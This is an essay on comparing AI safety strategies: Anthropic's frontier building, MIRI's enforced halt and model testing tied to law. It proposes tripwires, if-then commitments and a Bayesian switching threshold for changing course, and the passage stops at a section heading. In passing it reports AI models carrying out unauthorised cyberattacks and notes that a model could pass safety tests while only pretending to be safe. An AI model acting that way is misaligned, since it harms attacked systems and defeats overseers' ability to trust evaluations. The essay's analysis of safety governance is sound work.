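# Specifying in advance the evidence that would show an AI strategy is inferior

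## What it means for one AI strategy to be worse than another

An AI safety strategy is a plan for reducing catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, chosen over other plans that could use the same money, people or influence. Companies, research institutes, campaigners and legislators follow several such plans at once, and the plans conflict because some groups see as part of the danger what others see as the main safeguard. Few of these groups say in advance what evidence would show that a rival plan is better than their own. To do so, they would first have to settle what "better" and "worse" mean for such plans, and what observations would help compare them.

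Frontier AI means the most advanced models, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models now solve long problems on their own and write code for their developers, and they have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). People differ widely on what counts as a catastrophe. A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government ask a court to halt a model that threatens more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, has human extinction in mind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief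 executive, said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

### Three rival strategies

One plan is to build frontier models with a focus on safety and to set norms from inside the industry. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives three reasons for building: the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and if large models are very dangerous, nobody could gather convincing evidence of it without them. Anthropic concedes that safety-minded research may speed up the technology it worries about. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls the norm-setting half a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. He now also wants a slower pace, but he still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls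 for AI Slowdown*, 2026), because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that a safe version is possible. He adds that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe otherwise.

MIRI wants an enforced international halt to frontier AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025) make the case in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their paper compares four courses the world could take: an international halt, a US national project to reach superintelligence first, light regulation that leaves decisions to the companies, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects. MIRI considers the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all but the halt, mainly because the others let someone build systems that nobody knows how to steer. Under its plan, governments would first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and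 institutional means to monitor and stop AI development, for instance by tracking advanced chips. They would then probably use it to halt frontier development until researchers understand the systems well enough.

Others want to test models and tie legal duties to the results. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, works on the testing. It argues that once the danger is obvious, events could move too fast for a response, so the world needs early warnings based on evidence. On the legal side, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 under which a new regulator would run evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its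 measures would take 18 months to come into effect. A fourth bill, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine a model before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

Someone can consistently support more than one of these plans (the inside strategy, the halt strategy and the testing strategy, for short). Amodei himself has asked for mandatory testing, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and nobody could enforce a halt without much of the monitoring that testers want. But the plans compete for resources. A researcher who joins Anthropic is not available to METR, and a legislator who uses her influence on a testing bill has less left for a ban.

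### Failing, succeeding and being inferior

A strategy is inferior if one should expect it to do worse than an available alternative. Every strategy rests on a theory of change, the steps by which its supporters expect it to produce its result. In the inside strategy, roughly, a safety-focused company reaches the frontier and shows that safeguards are affordable, rivals copy them, governments turn them into law, and the risk falls.

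The definition compares a strategy with the available alternatives, so a strategy that reduces risk can still be inferior. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a foundation does nothing, 17% if it funds plan A and 12% if it spends the same money on plan B. Plan A is inferior because plan B reduces the risk more. If the chances were instead 90% with no funding, 88% with plan A and 89% with plan B, the foundation should fund plan A, even though it would usually fail to prevent catastrophe. The available alternatives also differ between organisations. MIRI could not train a frontier model, and Anthropic could hardly become a neutral tester of its competitors, so the same strategy may be inferior for one organisation and the best choice for another.

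To its supporters, the halt strategy seems to be failing without being inferior to the alternatives. No government has agreed to a halt, and MIRI acknowledges that one may not be politically feasible yet. It still recommends the plan because it considers every other option worse. To rebut this, a critic has to show that some other use of the same effort would reduce the risk more, not just that a halt is unlikely.

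Amodei's critics make the opposite charge, that his strategy succeeds but the success is not good enough. In November 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy", and gave hiring as an example of how the race to the top works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, largely accepts that this happens, but objects that Anthropic runs two races, one towards better practice and one towards superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. He believes the "top" is itself "woefully inadequate", which would make this a bad trade however well the copying works. Amodei's hiring example shows the mechanism operating, but neither he nor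 Mowshowitz compares the result with what Anthropic's people and money would have done elsewhere.

*Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the same question about the testing strategy, asking whether measuring AI capabilities is a good way to reduce the risk "compared to other strategies". Its main example is METR's best-known result, a graph of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The graph is very successful by ordinary standards. But the essay lists the venture capital firm Sequoia among its prominent users, because Sequoia presented the trend in January 2026 as the exponential curve to bet on. The essay concludes that the graph probably increases risk by attracting investment. A reader replied that the graph came out in March 2025 and so could not have influenced the models it had already measured.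 The essay's author is unsure and accepts that governments seem to learn from such work. Citations of the graph are weak evidence that anyone invested because of it. Still, whether measurement reduces risk more than other strategies would is the right kind of question, and counting METR's successes could not answer it.

### Why nobody can wait for the outcome

We can't compare AI strategies by seeing which one prevents a catastrophe, because the outcome happens only once, and if it is bad, the result may come too late for anyone to use. There is also no control group. Amodei believes that others would have built powerful AI without Anthropic, and less carefully, while Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic makes the others go faster. Settling this directly would require a second world without Anthropic.

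Even a good outcome would do little to show that a particular strategy helped. Someone who accepts Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that things go really badly already expects that they probably won't, with or without that strategy. The record so far is just as uninformative. Baker Botts notes that the incidents AI companies have disclosed include no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths, but supporters of every strategy can accept that without changing their minds. Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes even very hard tests for good behaviour might be safe, or it might only be pretending to be.

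That leaves intermediate predictions, which describe events that should happen early if a theory of change is right and would be less likely if it were wrong. How much one of these predictions should affect a decision depends on the switching threshold, the probability of a key hypothesis at which the alternative becomes the better choice. Each of the three strategies has at least one prediction for which some evidence is already available.

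Anthropic itself named several effects it expected from the inside strategy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 promised stricter safeguards once a model crossed set levels of capability, and the company expected rivals to adopt similar policies. It also expected that when a model crossed a level, its evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Announcing the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that rivals had adopted similar policies, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly similar frameworks within months, but that wider agreement about risk had mostly not developed.

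MIRI predicts that a "warning shot", an AI disaster that the United States or the world recognised as a sign of imminent catastrophe, could produce broad consensus for a short pause, during which governments could prepare a lasting one. The cyberattacks of 2026 were a mild test of this prediction, and the response was mixed. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked their government to back a ban on superintelligence, but it declined, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill for a permanent ban. American opinion has moved a long way, and 67% say AI is advancing too quickly while 2% say too slowly, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026). Yet President Trump opposes binding rules, and the accord he and the companies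 signed in September is voluntary. Wiblin thinks it would be pretty hard to find the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto.

The testing strategy needs tests that give clear answers in time for someone to act on them. Anthropic's experience testing its models for biological weapons risk is evidence that this need is hard to meet. Its models eventually passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company then supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are also available. This evidence comes from one developer in one field, and a test for a different danger may well give a clearer result.

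### When a prediction fails

Philosophers of science have argued for most of a century about what to do when a prediction fails, and their answers apply fairly well to strategies. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out something observers could in principle see. MIRI's statement about warning shots, that a disaster *could* bring consensus, is weak by that standard because no sequence of events would contradict it. To make it falsifiable, MIRI would have to specify what size of incident should bring what response, and by when.

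Anthropic's expectation about its capability levels ruled out models reaching those levels while the rest of the world stayed largely unpersuaded. Something close to that happened. A strict follower of Popper would reject that step in the chain, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* came close to doing so, writing that people should "downweight the theory of change" of such policies because it had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation. Other steps survive, since the policy did push Anthropic to build stronger safeguards, which it activated in May 2025. A refuted step also does not make a strategy inferior, because rival strategies may have failed at more important steps.

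A further difficulty is the Duhem-Quine problem, named after Pierre Duhem and Willard Van Orman Quine. A theory yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's laws, astronomers kept the laws and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

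Anthropic's account of its own failed prediction has this form. T is the claim that a company which sets thresholds and acts on them will bring others along. A is the assumption that tests can show when a model has crossed a threshold, and B is the assumption that governments will listen. Anthropic keeps T and blames the other two, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature and the political climate had turned against regulation. Both excuses may be true, but the side assumptions of the inside strategy are central to its rivals. If tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, the testing strategy is weakened more than the inside strategy. If governments will not act, a halt becomes even less likely. MIRI could correctly reply that unreliable tests make a halt more necessary, but that would not make governments more willing to impose one. So a prediction can fail and leave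 the ranking of the strategies roughly unchanged.

If a defender can always blame a side assumption, we need a way to tell an honest repair from an evasion. Imre Lakatos offered one in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls the larger project a radical revision of Popper's criterion. He argued that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core that its members do not give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they revise when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the revisions only absorb failures. Proposing Neptune was a progressive repair. Astronomers later proposed another hidden planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's orbit also strayed,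 but nobody ever found it.

For the inside strategy, the hard core is the belief that a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer than it would be without one. Anthropic revised the protective belt in February 2026. It separated what it would do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, replaced some firm commitments with public goals that it grades itself on, and promised regular reports on the risks of its models. It also predicted that publishing the gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations could raise public awareness and so improve policy. This prediction is new, as Lakatos asks, but so loose that hardly any result could count against it. The American bills of December 2026 are weak evidence for it, because the Associated Press connects the pressure on Congress with rogue cyberattacks, warnings from many sources and a scandal over the sale of Nvidia's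 chips to China, any of which could have produced the bills without Anthropic's reports.

Lakatos also held that a programme gives way only to a better rival, never to failures alone, and a strategy is likewise inferior only to another strategy. But he set no time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so its members can always ask for a few more years, and Paul Feyerabend objected in the same 1970 volume that a standard with no deadline rules nothing out. The missing deadline matters more for AI than it did for astronomy. A supporter of the halt can say after each incident that the next one will be large enough to bring a pause, and a supporter of the inside strategy can say the same of the next report or the next Congress. Both can go on doing this indefinitely unless they fixed a date or a size beforehand.

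## Tripwires, conditional commitments and mind-changing criteria

People can fix a date or a size in advance with three kinds of statement, which commit them to different degrees. A tripwire is an observable event or measured value, named beforehand, that triggers a review or a change of course. A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise of the form "if we observe X, we will do Y". A mind-changing criterion states what evidence would change its author's view, without promising a particular action.

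Suppose a foundation funds tests of AI models because it expects governments to act on the results. It sets a tripwire by announcing that it will review the programme if fewer than two G7 governments have delayed a model's release over a test result by the end of 2028. It makes a conditional commitment by promising to move half the money to campaigning for a halt if that happens. The director gives a mind-changing criterion if she says only that such a low count would persuade her that campaigning was the better use of the money. She could be sincere and still leave the grants where they are, because her board disagrees or because the foundation would lose too much in staff, trust and time by changing course.

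A forecast can use the same words as a mind-changing criterion without committing anyone to anything. A director who sees a 70% chance that two governments will act has not said what she will do if they don't. If she bets on it and loses, she pays the bet and can keep the same strategy. A performance target of two governments by 2028 doesn't specify an alternative plan, and people who miss a target usually try harder. Someone who warns that the world is in trouble if governments ignore test results is asking other people to change what they do.

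All three kinds of statement have to be written before the evidence arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that AI companies should behave as if they had written conditions in 2020, such as an AI showing what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It claims that models have now met, or nearly met, every condition on its list, and that companies should therefore pause. But the author wrote the list after seeing what the models did, even if people might well have written a similar one in 2020. A supporter of building AI could just as easily write a list of 2020 conditions that no model has met.

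### Seven parts of a condition

A full condition has seven parts. The table takes them from the foundation's conditional commitment, with a few details added.

| Part | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Government decisions to delay a release because of a test result | Staff point to papers, citations and meetings as proof that testing works |
| Threshold | Fewer than two governments | One short delay is a success to supporters and a failure to critics |
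| Deadline | 31 December 2028 | Government action is always about to come |
| Judge | Three named outsiders | The head of the testing programme decides whether a delay was "because of" a test |
| Action | Half the budget goes to campaigning for a halt | The foundation admits that it was wrong and renews the grants |
| Revision rule | Changes only before 2028, in public and with reasons | In November 2028 the staff lower the threshold to one |
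| Escape clause | The promise lapses if developers have stopped releasing frontier models | A halt is already in force, and the foundation must still pay to campaign for one |

Not every condition needs all seven. The deadline is essential when the trigger is something failing to happen, as here, because without a deadline it could always still happen later. When the trigger is an event, such as a model passing a test, the author can omit the deadline but needs a schedule of checks, since nobody will notice a model crossing a threshold between tests.

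### Where if-then commitments came from

The conditional commitments that AI developers publish originated with METR, which was still called ARC Evals in 2023. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, by METR's policy director (Painter, 2025), dates the first formulation to early 2023 and credits advisers including the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The newsletter Transformer also names Holden Karnofsky and the British government among the pioneers. Anthropic was the first to put the idea into practice, in a policy that took effect on 19 September 2023, and it thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework.

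A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general design. Scaling here means making AI systems more capable than any before them. A good policy was to have five components:

- limits, the observations that would make further scaling unsafe
- protections, the safeguards needed to contain the risk
- evaluation, the procedure for catching early warning signs
- response, including whether the developer is ready to pause
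- accountability, meaning how outsiders can check on the developer and how the policy may change

These cover most of the seven parts. The limits contain the indicator and threshold, evaluation replaces a deadline, protections and response are the action, and accountability covers the judge and the revision rule.

METR also suggested an escape clause under which a developer could keep scaling if it found the risk from its competitors unacceptably high and had tried everything else. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. More than a year later, Painter was still asking what such a clause would require of a company, including what would count as calling for state intervention.

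Karnofsky worked with METR on these policies in 2023 and wrote three pieces about them in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, which is relevant to his judgments about what developers can reasonably promise. He credits the name "if-then commitments" to an earlier paper. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended commitments under that name in the journal *Science* in 2024, according to *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*.

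Karnofsky (2024) gives a detailed example of a tripwire in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He imagines a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The tripwire is a model's ability to advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer of such a model may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not even keep the model.

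Karnofsky's second piece, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposes six tripwires, including much cheaper mass persuasion, much faster discovery of software vulnerabilities and the automation of AI research. He looked for abilities that might emerge fairly soon, that would need difficult safeguards, and that carried a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He also found the companies' own thresholds vague, such as OpenAI's reference to "meaningfully improved assistance". Vague wording does little harm while models fail easy tests, because a model that can't answer textbook questions about pathogens is far from the threshold on any reading. Once models pass those tests, the wording is too vague to determine whether they have reached the threshold. Karnofsky therefore proposes limit evals, the hardest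 relevant tests that anyone could run within a year or so, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. He leaves enforcement and accountability aside, so he doesn't specify who would decide whether a tripwire had been crossed.

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024) favours releasing policies early and improving them through use. That is sensible for a young field, but if everyone expects a company to rewrite its promise every year, the promise is worth little until the company says who may rewrite it and when. Anthropic has since revised its policy more than once.

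### Why a capability tripwire does not test a strategy

METR meant these policies to appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry. Karnofsky writes that developers can adopt them without agreeing on whether the danger is imminent, and Painter likes that they "sidestep" the argument about how fast AI will advance. That helps get them adopted, but it also means that a crossed tripwire gives neither side a reason to change its mind. Supporters of the halt strategy and supporters of the inside strategy can both expect models to become able to help with biological weapons. When Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards in May 2025, halt supporters could see a company building dangerous models, while inside supporters could see a company protecting the public from them.

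The required action, adding safeguards or waiting until they are in place, also keeps the developer on the same strategy. Even a pause, the strongest response in METR's design, ends when the protections are good enough, and nobody has to ask then whether the company's people and money would have done more good elsewhere.

A condition tests a strategy when it concerns a step in the theory of change about which supporters of a rival strategy would make a different prediction. In 2023 METR thought it realistic to hope that several developers would have reasonably strong policies within months, that outsiders would then criticise and improve them, and that the tested practices would feed into regulation. In September 2024 Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which voluntary policies would spread over one or two years, followed by formal standards and outside audits, with regulation possible "imaginably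 as soon as two or so years from now". Someone who expects companies and governments to delay would have predicted something else about these steps. But METR and Karnofsky gave only forecasts, and fairly hedged ones. To set a condition on the strategy, either could have added that they would put their effort into another plan if no government had made such commitments binding by a given date.

How developers respond to crossing a capability tripwire can be evidence about a strategy, even though the crossing itself is not. If developers repeatedly reach a threshold without the promised safeguards and continue under an escape clause, that counts against the belief that companies can restrain themselves. Someone could turn this into a condition by specifying a number of such cases and a date.

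### Anthropic's three scenarios

The essay in which Anthropic explained why it builds frontier models, *Core views on AI safety*, also describes a world in which building them would be a mistake. Anthropic divides the possible difficulty of making AI safe into three scenarios and gives itself a role in each:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. Anthropic might then turn to helping policymakers with the wider effects of AI on society.
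- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but enough work can prevent it, and Anthropic's main job is to find safe methods and spread them.
- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic would gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous AI. In a nearly pessimistic one it might support halting AI progress while safety research goes on.

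The text includes an action and an indicator, but no threshold. The action is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic writes that in a pessimistic scenario "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", but it gives itself the job of producing evidence and warning others, and never says at what point it would stop training its own models. The indicator is the failure of safety techniques, which Anthropic calls a "key indicator" that the problem has no solution. Because Anthropic doesn't specify how many techniques must fail, or how badly, a reader could take any failure as a sign of the harder end of the intermediate scenario, where the right response is to keep working.

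Anthropic also sets no deadline and names no outside judge of which scenario holds. It did plan to let an independent organisation evaluate its models, but that is a narrower job. It writes that it will change research directions if other work looks more promising, which is more a willingness to revise than a rule for doing so. It includes no escape clause, and hardly needs one when the commitment is this loose.

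Anthropic said it was vague because signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot". Its default is therefore to act as though the scenario might be real until there is sufficient evidence that it isn't. This puts the burden of proof on the optimists, and Anthropic deserves some credit for that. But a company can follow this default just by building carefully, so it does not help anyone choose between building and halting.

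Anthropic's essay describes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand. Anthropic thought that distinguishing a safe model from one that only pretends to be safe was "nearly impossible" with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with this one. It could have set a sharper condition by writing that it would treat the pessimistic scenario as likely if, by some date, its researchers still missed most cases of deception that colleagues had secretly planted in a large model. Anthropic instead published a mind-changing criterion with a loosely worded action attached.

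### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan rests on five assumptions:

1. Developers will keep to the current paradigm, which combines large amounts of computing power and data with learning and search.
2. AI abilities will not stop at human level.
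3. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and it could be before 2030.
4. AI may speed up research on AI.
5. Abilities will not make large jumps unless computing power, data or research effort do.

They name two developments that would falsify the first assumption. The first is that progress slows to an indefinite crawl before models become dangerous enough to cause severe harm. Much of their research would then matter less, but the danger would also be smaller, and they expect the plan to fail "relatively gracefully". The second is that a new paradigm replaces the current one, such as systems that hardly learn at all or computer emulations of human minds. In that case, they write, "we will need to fundamentally reconsider our approach". This is a tripwire, since it names an event and a review that would follow, but it is vague. Nobody can say how slow progress must be to count as a crawl,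 or how much of the field must switch to new methods before the old paradigm is gone.

The fifth assumption comes closer to having thresholds. Shah and colleagues can tolerate sudden improvements as long as no single jump takes a model from hopeless to reliable at a task, jumps are rare enough to handle with reasonable resources, and each one affects only one narrow ability. They observe that performance on narrow tasks almost never jumps from chance level to above 90% in one round of scaling. They could turn this observation into a threshold by saying how many such jumps would be too many.

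An exact number does appear under the fourth assumption, in a model of research borrowed from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into it. Then

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

where θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers c, better software means more research effort, so I = cA. Substituting gives

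dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β + 1)

Growth is then hyperbolic, which is faster than any exponential, whenever λ/β is above 1. The best data come from computer chess, where the ratio is about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so it is only slightly more than one standard error below 1. In other areas the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The threshold is precise, but Shah and colleagues assume only that runaway growth is plausible, so only an estimate confidently below 1 would count against that assumption, and they don't say what they would do if one appeared.

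The remaining parts are underdeveloped. They looked for evidence about the current paradigm as far ahead as 2030, but scheduled no review for that year. They call the plan exploratory and expect it to evolve, but they set no rule for changing it and include no escape clause. No outsider judges whether an assumption has failed, although they leave it to society to decide which harms count as severe.

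The "approach" is a set of methods for making AGI safe, and neither falsifying event would lead the company to reconsider whether to build AGI. The assumptions do, however, support a choice between kinds of safety research. Shah and colleagues concentrate on methods that developers can quickly add to current systems. Other work might give stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. If it became clear that powerful AI was decades away, slower research would look much better by their own reasoning. They come close to stating this condition, which could be used to decide when to change strategy.

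### Hard cases

Some conditions depend on what their author believes rather than on anything others can observe. One example is Amodei's statement that Anthropic "would stop" if it changed its mind about the need to build, which specifies an action but no observable indicator. Any sensible person drops a plan they no longer believe in, so the promise rules out very little, and someone with a lot to lose can put off changing their mind. The Future Fund, a grantmaker, did better in 2022 when it published the probabilities at which its plans would change, but the changes still depended on the fund's own beliefs.

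Still, a condition on belief can cover evidence that was not listed in advance. Karnofsky warns that today's if-then commitments may come to look ill-conceived and that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of yet. Such a condition works best as a backstop to a few named observations that its author says would shift the belief by a stated amount.

A second difficulty arises when the party that would have to stop also decides whether it must, because it can get the answer it wants without cheating. Karnofsky notes that a model that looks weak in testing may do much better with other prompts, further training or more tools. A half-hearted test therefore gives a comforting result. Painter complains that companies' reports on their models can easily read like a list of what the testers happened to try. He wants evidence that the testers gave the model harder and harder tasks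 until it failed, and he wants outside experts to review the results. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised independent audits, but let OpenAI's own advisory group, leadership and board decide how often to hold them.

An independent judge also needs a clear threshold. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a repost of the essay that reported the *Science* recommendation, proposes that countries stop when AI comes too close to escaping human control, and that government AI safety institutes decide when that is. One reader objected that this left the crucial details of the solution to somebody else. The objection is fair, but how much it matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold is a public number, anyone can check it, and it hardly matters who the official judge is. A threshold like "sufficient evidence" leaves the decision to the judge, who should not be the company that would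 have to stop.

In the last case, a commitment depends on a loosely defined word. OpenAI's Charter promises to help a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, so the promise depends on what counts as AGI. The Charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but people could disagree about which work to count and how much of it is "most". Shah and colleagues set a more precise level, a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but honest people could still disagree about what counts as "a wide range". The forecasts they review use other definitions. One requires AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, and another requires machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI could easily meet one definition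 years before another, so a promise that takes effect "when AGI arrives" could come due at very different times depending on the definition.

The most exact of these criteria is a version of the Turing test in which three judges each spend two hours interviewing an AI and two hours with each of three humans. The AI passes if it fools at least two of the judges. The result would leave little room for argument, but a system might pass and be useless at research, or be able to run a laboratory and fail because it types too fast to seem human. Karnofsky's limit evals are meant to be both exact and relevant. They test whether a model can do a specified task that is nearly as hard as causing the harm itself. They are expensive, and a model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but an organisation that names such a test has at least told everyone which result would oblige it to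 act.

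## Calculating how much evidence should reverse the choice

An organisation that has found a good indicator still has to decide how strong a result must be to justify changing strategy. It can calculate this if it puts numbers on how well each strategy would do. Medical researchers worked out the same short calculation decades ago for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain.

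### The switching threshold

Suppose an organisation follows strategy A and could move to strategy B, and that the better choice depends on whether some hypothesis H is true. Let a1 be the probability of success (meaning that no catastrophe happens) under A if H is true, and a0 the probability under A if H is false. Let b1 and b0 be the matching probabilities for B. The switching cost c is the amount of success probability the organisation would lose by moving, through lost staff, trust, access and time. If p is the probability of H, the expected success of each strategy is

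A: p · a1 + (1 − p) · a0

B: p · b1 + (1 − p) · b0 − c

B is better when the second line is larger than the first, which happens when

p · (b1 − a1) − (1 − p) · (a0 − b0) > c

The first term is what B gains if H is true, times the chance of that, and the second is what B loses if H is false, times the chance of that. The difference has to be larger than the switching cost. Solving for p gives

p > (a0 − b0 + c) / [(b1 − a1) + (a0 − b0)]

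and the right-hand side is the switching threshold.

The derivation assumes that B does better if H is true and that A does better otherwise, which some people would reject. MIRI, for example, may well think that working for a halt is the better plan whether or not governments are ready to agree to one. No evidence about governments can reverse the choice for someone who thinks this, so a critic has to argue about the success probabilities instead. A high switching cost can also make evidence useless. If c is as large as b1 − a1, the threshold reaches 1, and the organisation should stay with A even if it is certain of H.

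In medicine, H is the hypothesis that the patient has the disease, and B is the treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic rule, which is to treat when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). This is the same formula if the benefit of treating a patient with the disease is b1 − a1 − c and the harm of treating a patient without it is a0 − b0 + c. The paper also reports that doctors have not used the rule widely, because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. An AI organisation might also find its own result implausible.

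### An invented example

Let A be work inside a frontier developer, B a campaign for an enforced halt, and H the hypothesis that governments would agree to a halt within three years. All the numbers that follow are invented.

| Probability of success | Governments would agree | Governments would not agree |
|---|---|---|
| A: work inside a developer | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B: campaign for a halt | 0.85 | 0.50 |

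The campaign gains 0.15 if governments would agree and loses 0.10 if they wouldn't, so switching to it is better when the probability that they would agree is above 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40. If the switch itself loses 0.02, this threshold rises to 0.12 / 0.25 = 0.48.

The organisation initially gives H a probability of 0.20. At that probability, staying with A has an expected success of 0.62 and switching has 0.55, so the organisation stays. It also names a signal to watch for, such as a joint American and Chinese statement in favour of inspecting each other's AI chips. It puts the chance of such a statement at 60% if governments would agree to a halt and 10% if they wouldn't. The signal is therefore six times as probable if H is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 6.

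Likelihood ratios are easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.20 means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by the ratio of 6 gives odds of 6 to 4, or a probability of 0.60. This is above the threshold of 0.48, so the organisation should switch. If no statement comes, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.90, or about 0.44. The odds then fall to 1 to 9, and the probability falls to 0.10.

A signal with a ratio of 3 would bring the odds to 3 to 4 and the probability to about 0.43. The organisation should then stay with A, although the same signal would have been enough if switching cost nothing. To find the smallest ratio that would justify a switch, divide the odds at the threshold by the odds at the start:

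(0.48 / 0.52) / (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 3.7

If someone publishes a threshold and a starting probability, outsiders can calculate how much evidence should reverse the choice. They can use that number to judge evidence that nobody thought to list.

The example also shows why bad news is often irrelevant to the choice. Suppose researchers find that advanced models are much harder to control than expected, and all four success probabilities fall by 0.20. Everyone should be more worried, but the differences between the strategies are the same, so the threshold is still 0.48 and the ranking doesn't change. If the news instead halved all four probabilities, the threshold without a switching cost would still be 0.40. With the switching cost of 0.02, it would rise from 0.48 to 0.56, because there would be less to gain from the better strategy while the switching cost would be unchanged.

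### Expected evidence has to balance

Before it knows whether the signal will come, the organisation can work out the chance of seeing it. There is a 0.20 chance that H is true, in which case the signal comes 60% of the time, and a 0.80 chance that H is false, in which case it comes 10% of the time. The total is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. So the organisation has a 20% chance of ending up at 0.60 and an 80% chance of ending up at 0.10, and the average of the two is

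0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20

which is where it started. This holds for any signal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by one of MIRI's founders, names the rule and derives it from the ordinary laws of probability. A likely small change in one direction has to balance an unlikely large change in the other.

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, since witches try to look virtuous. Anyone who saw only one trial would have heard only one of these arguments. Yudkowsky says that scientists write down their predictions in advance for this reason.

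AI strategists can make the same mistake. A campaigner may say that government action after a serious incident would show that a halt is within reach. She then has to accept that inaction after an incident makes a halt less likely, and she can't treat it as a sign that pressure is building. The more confident she was that governments would act, the more their inaction should change her mind.

### What watching for the signal is worth

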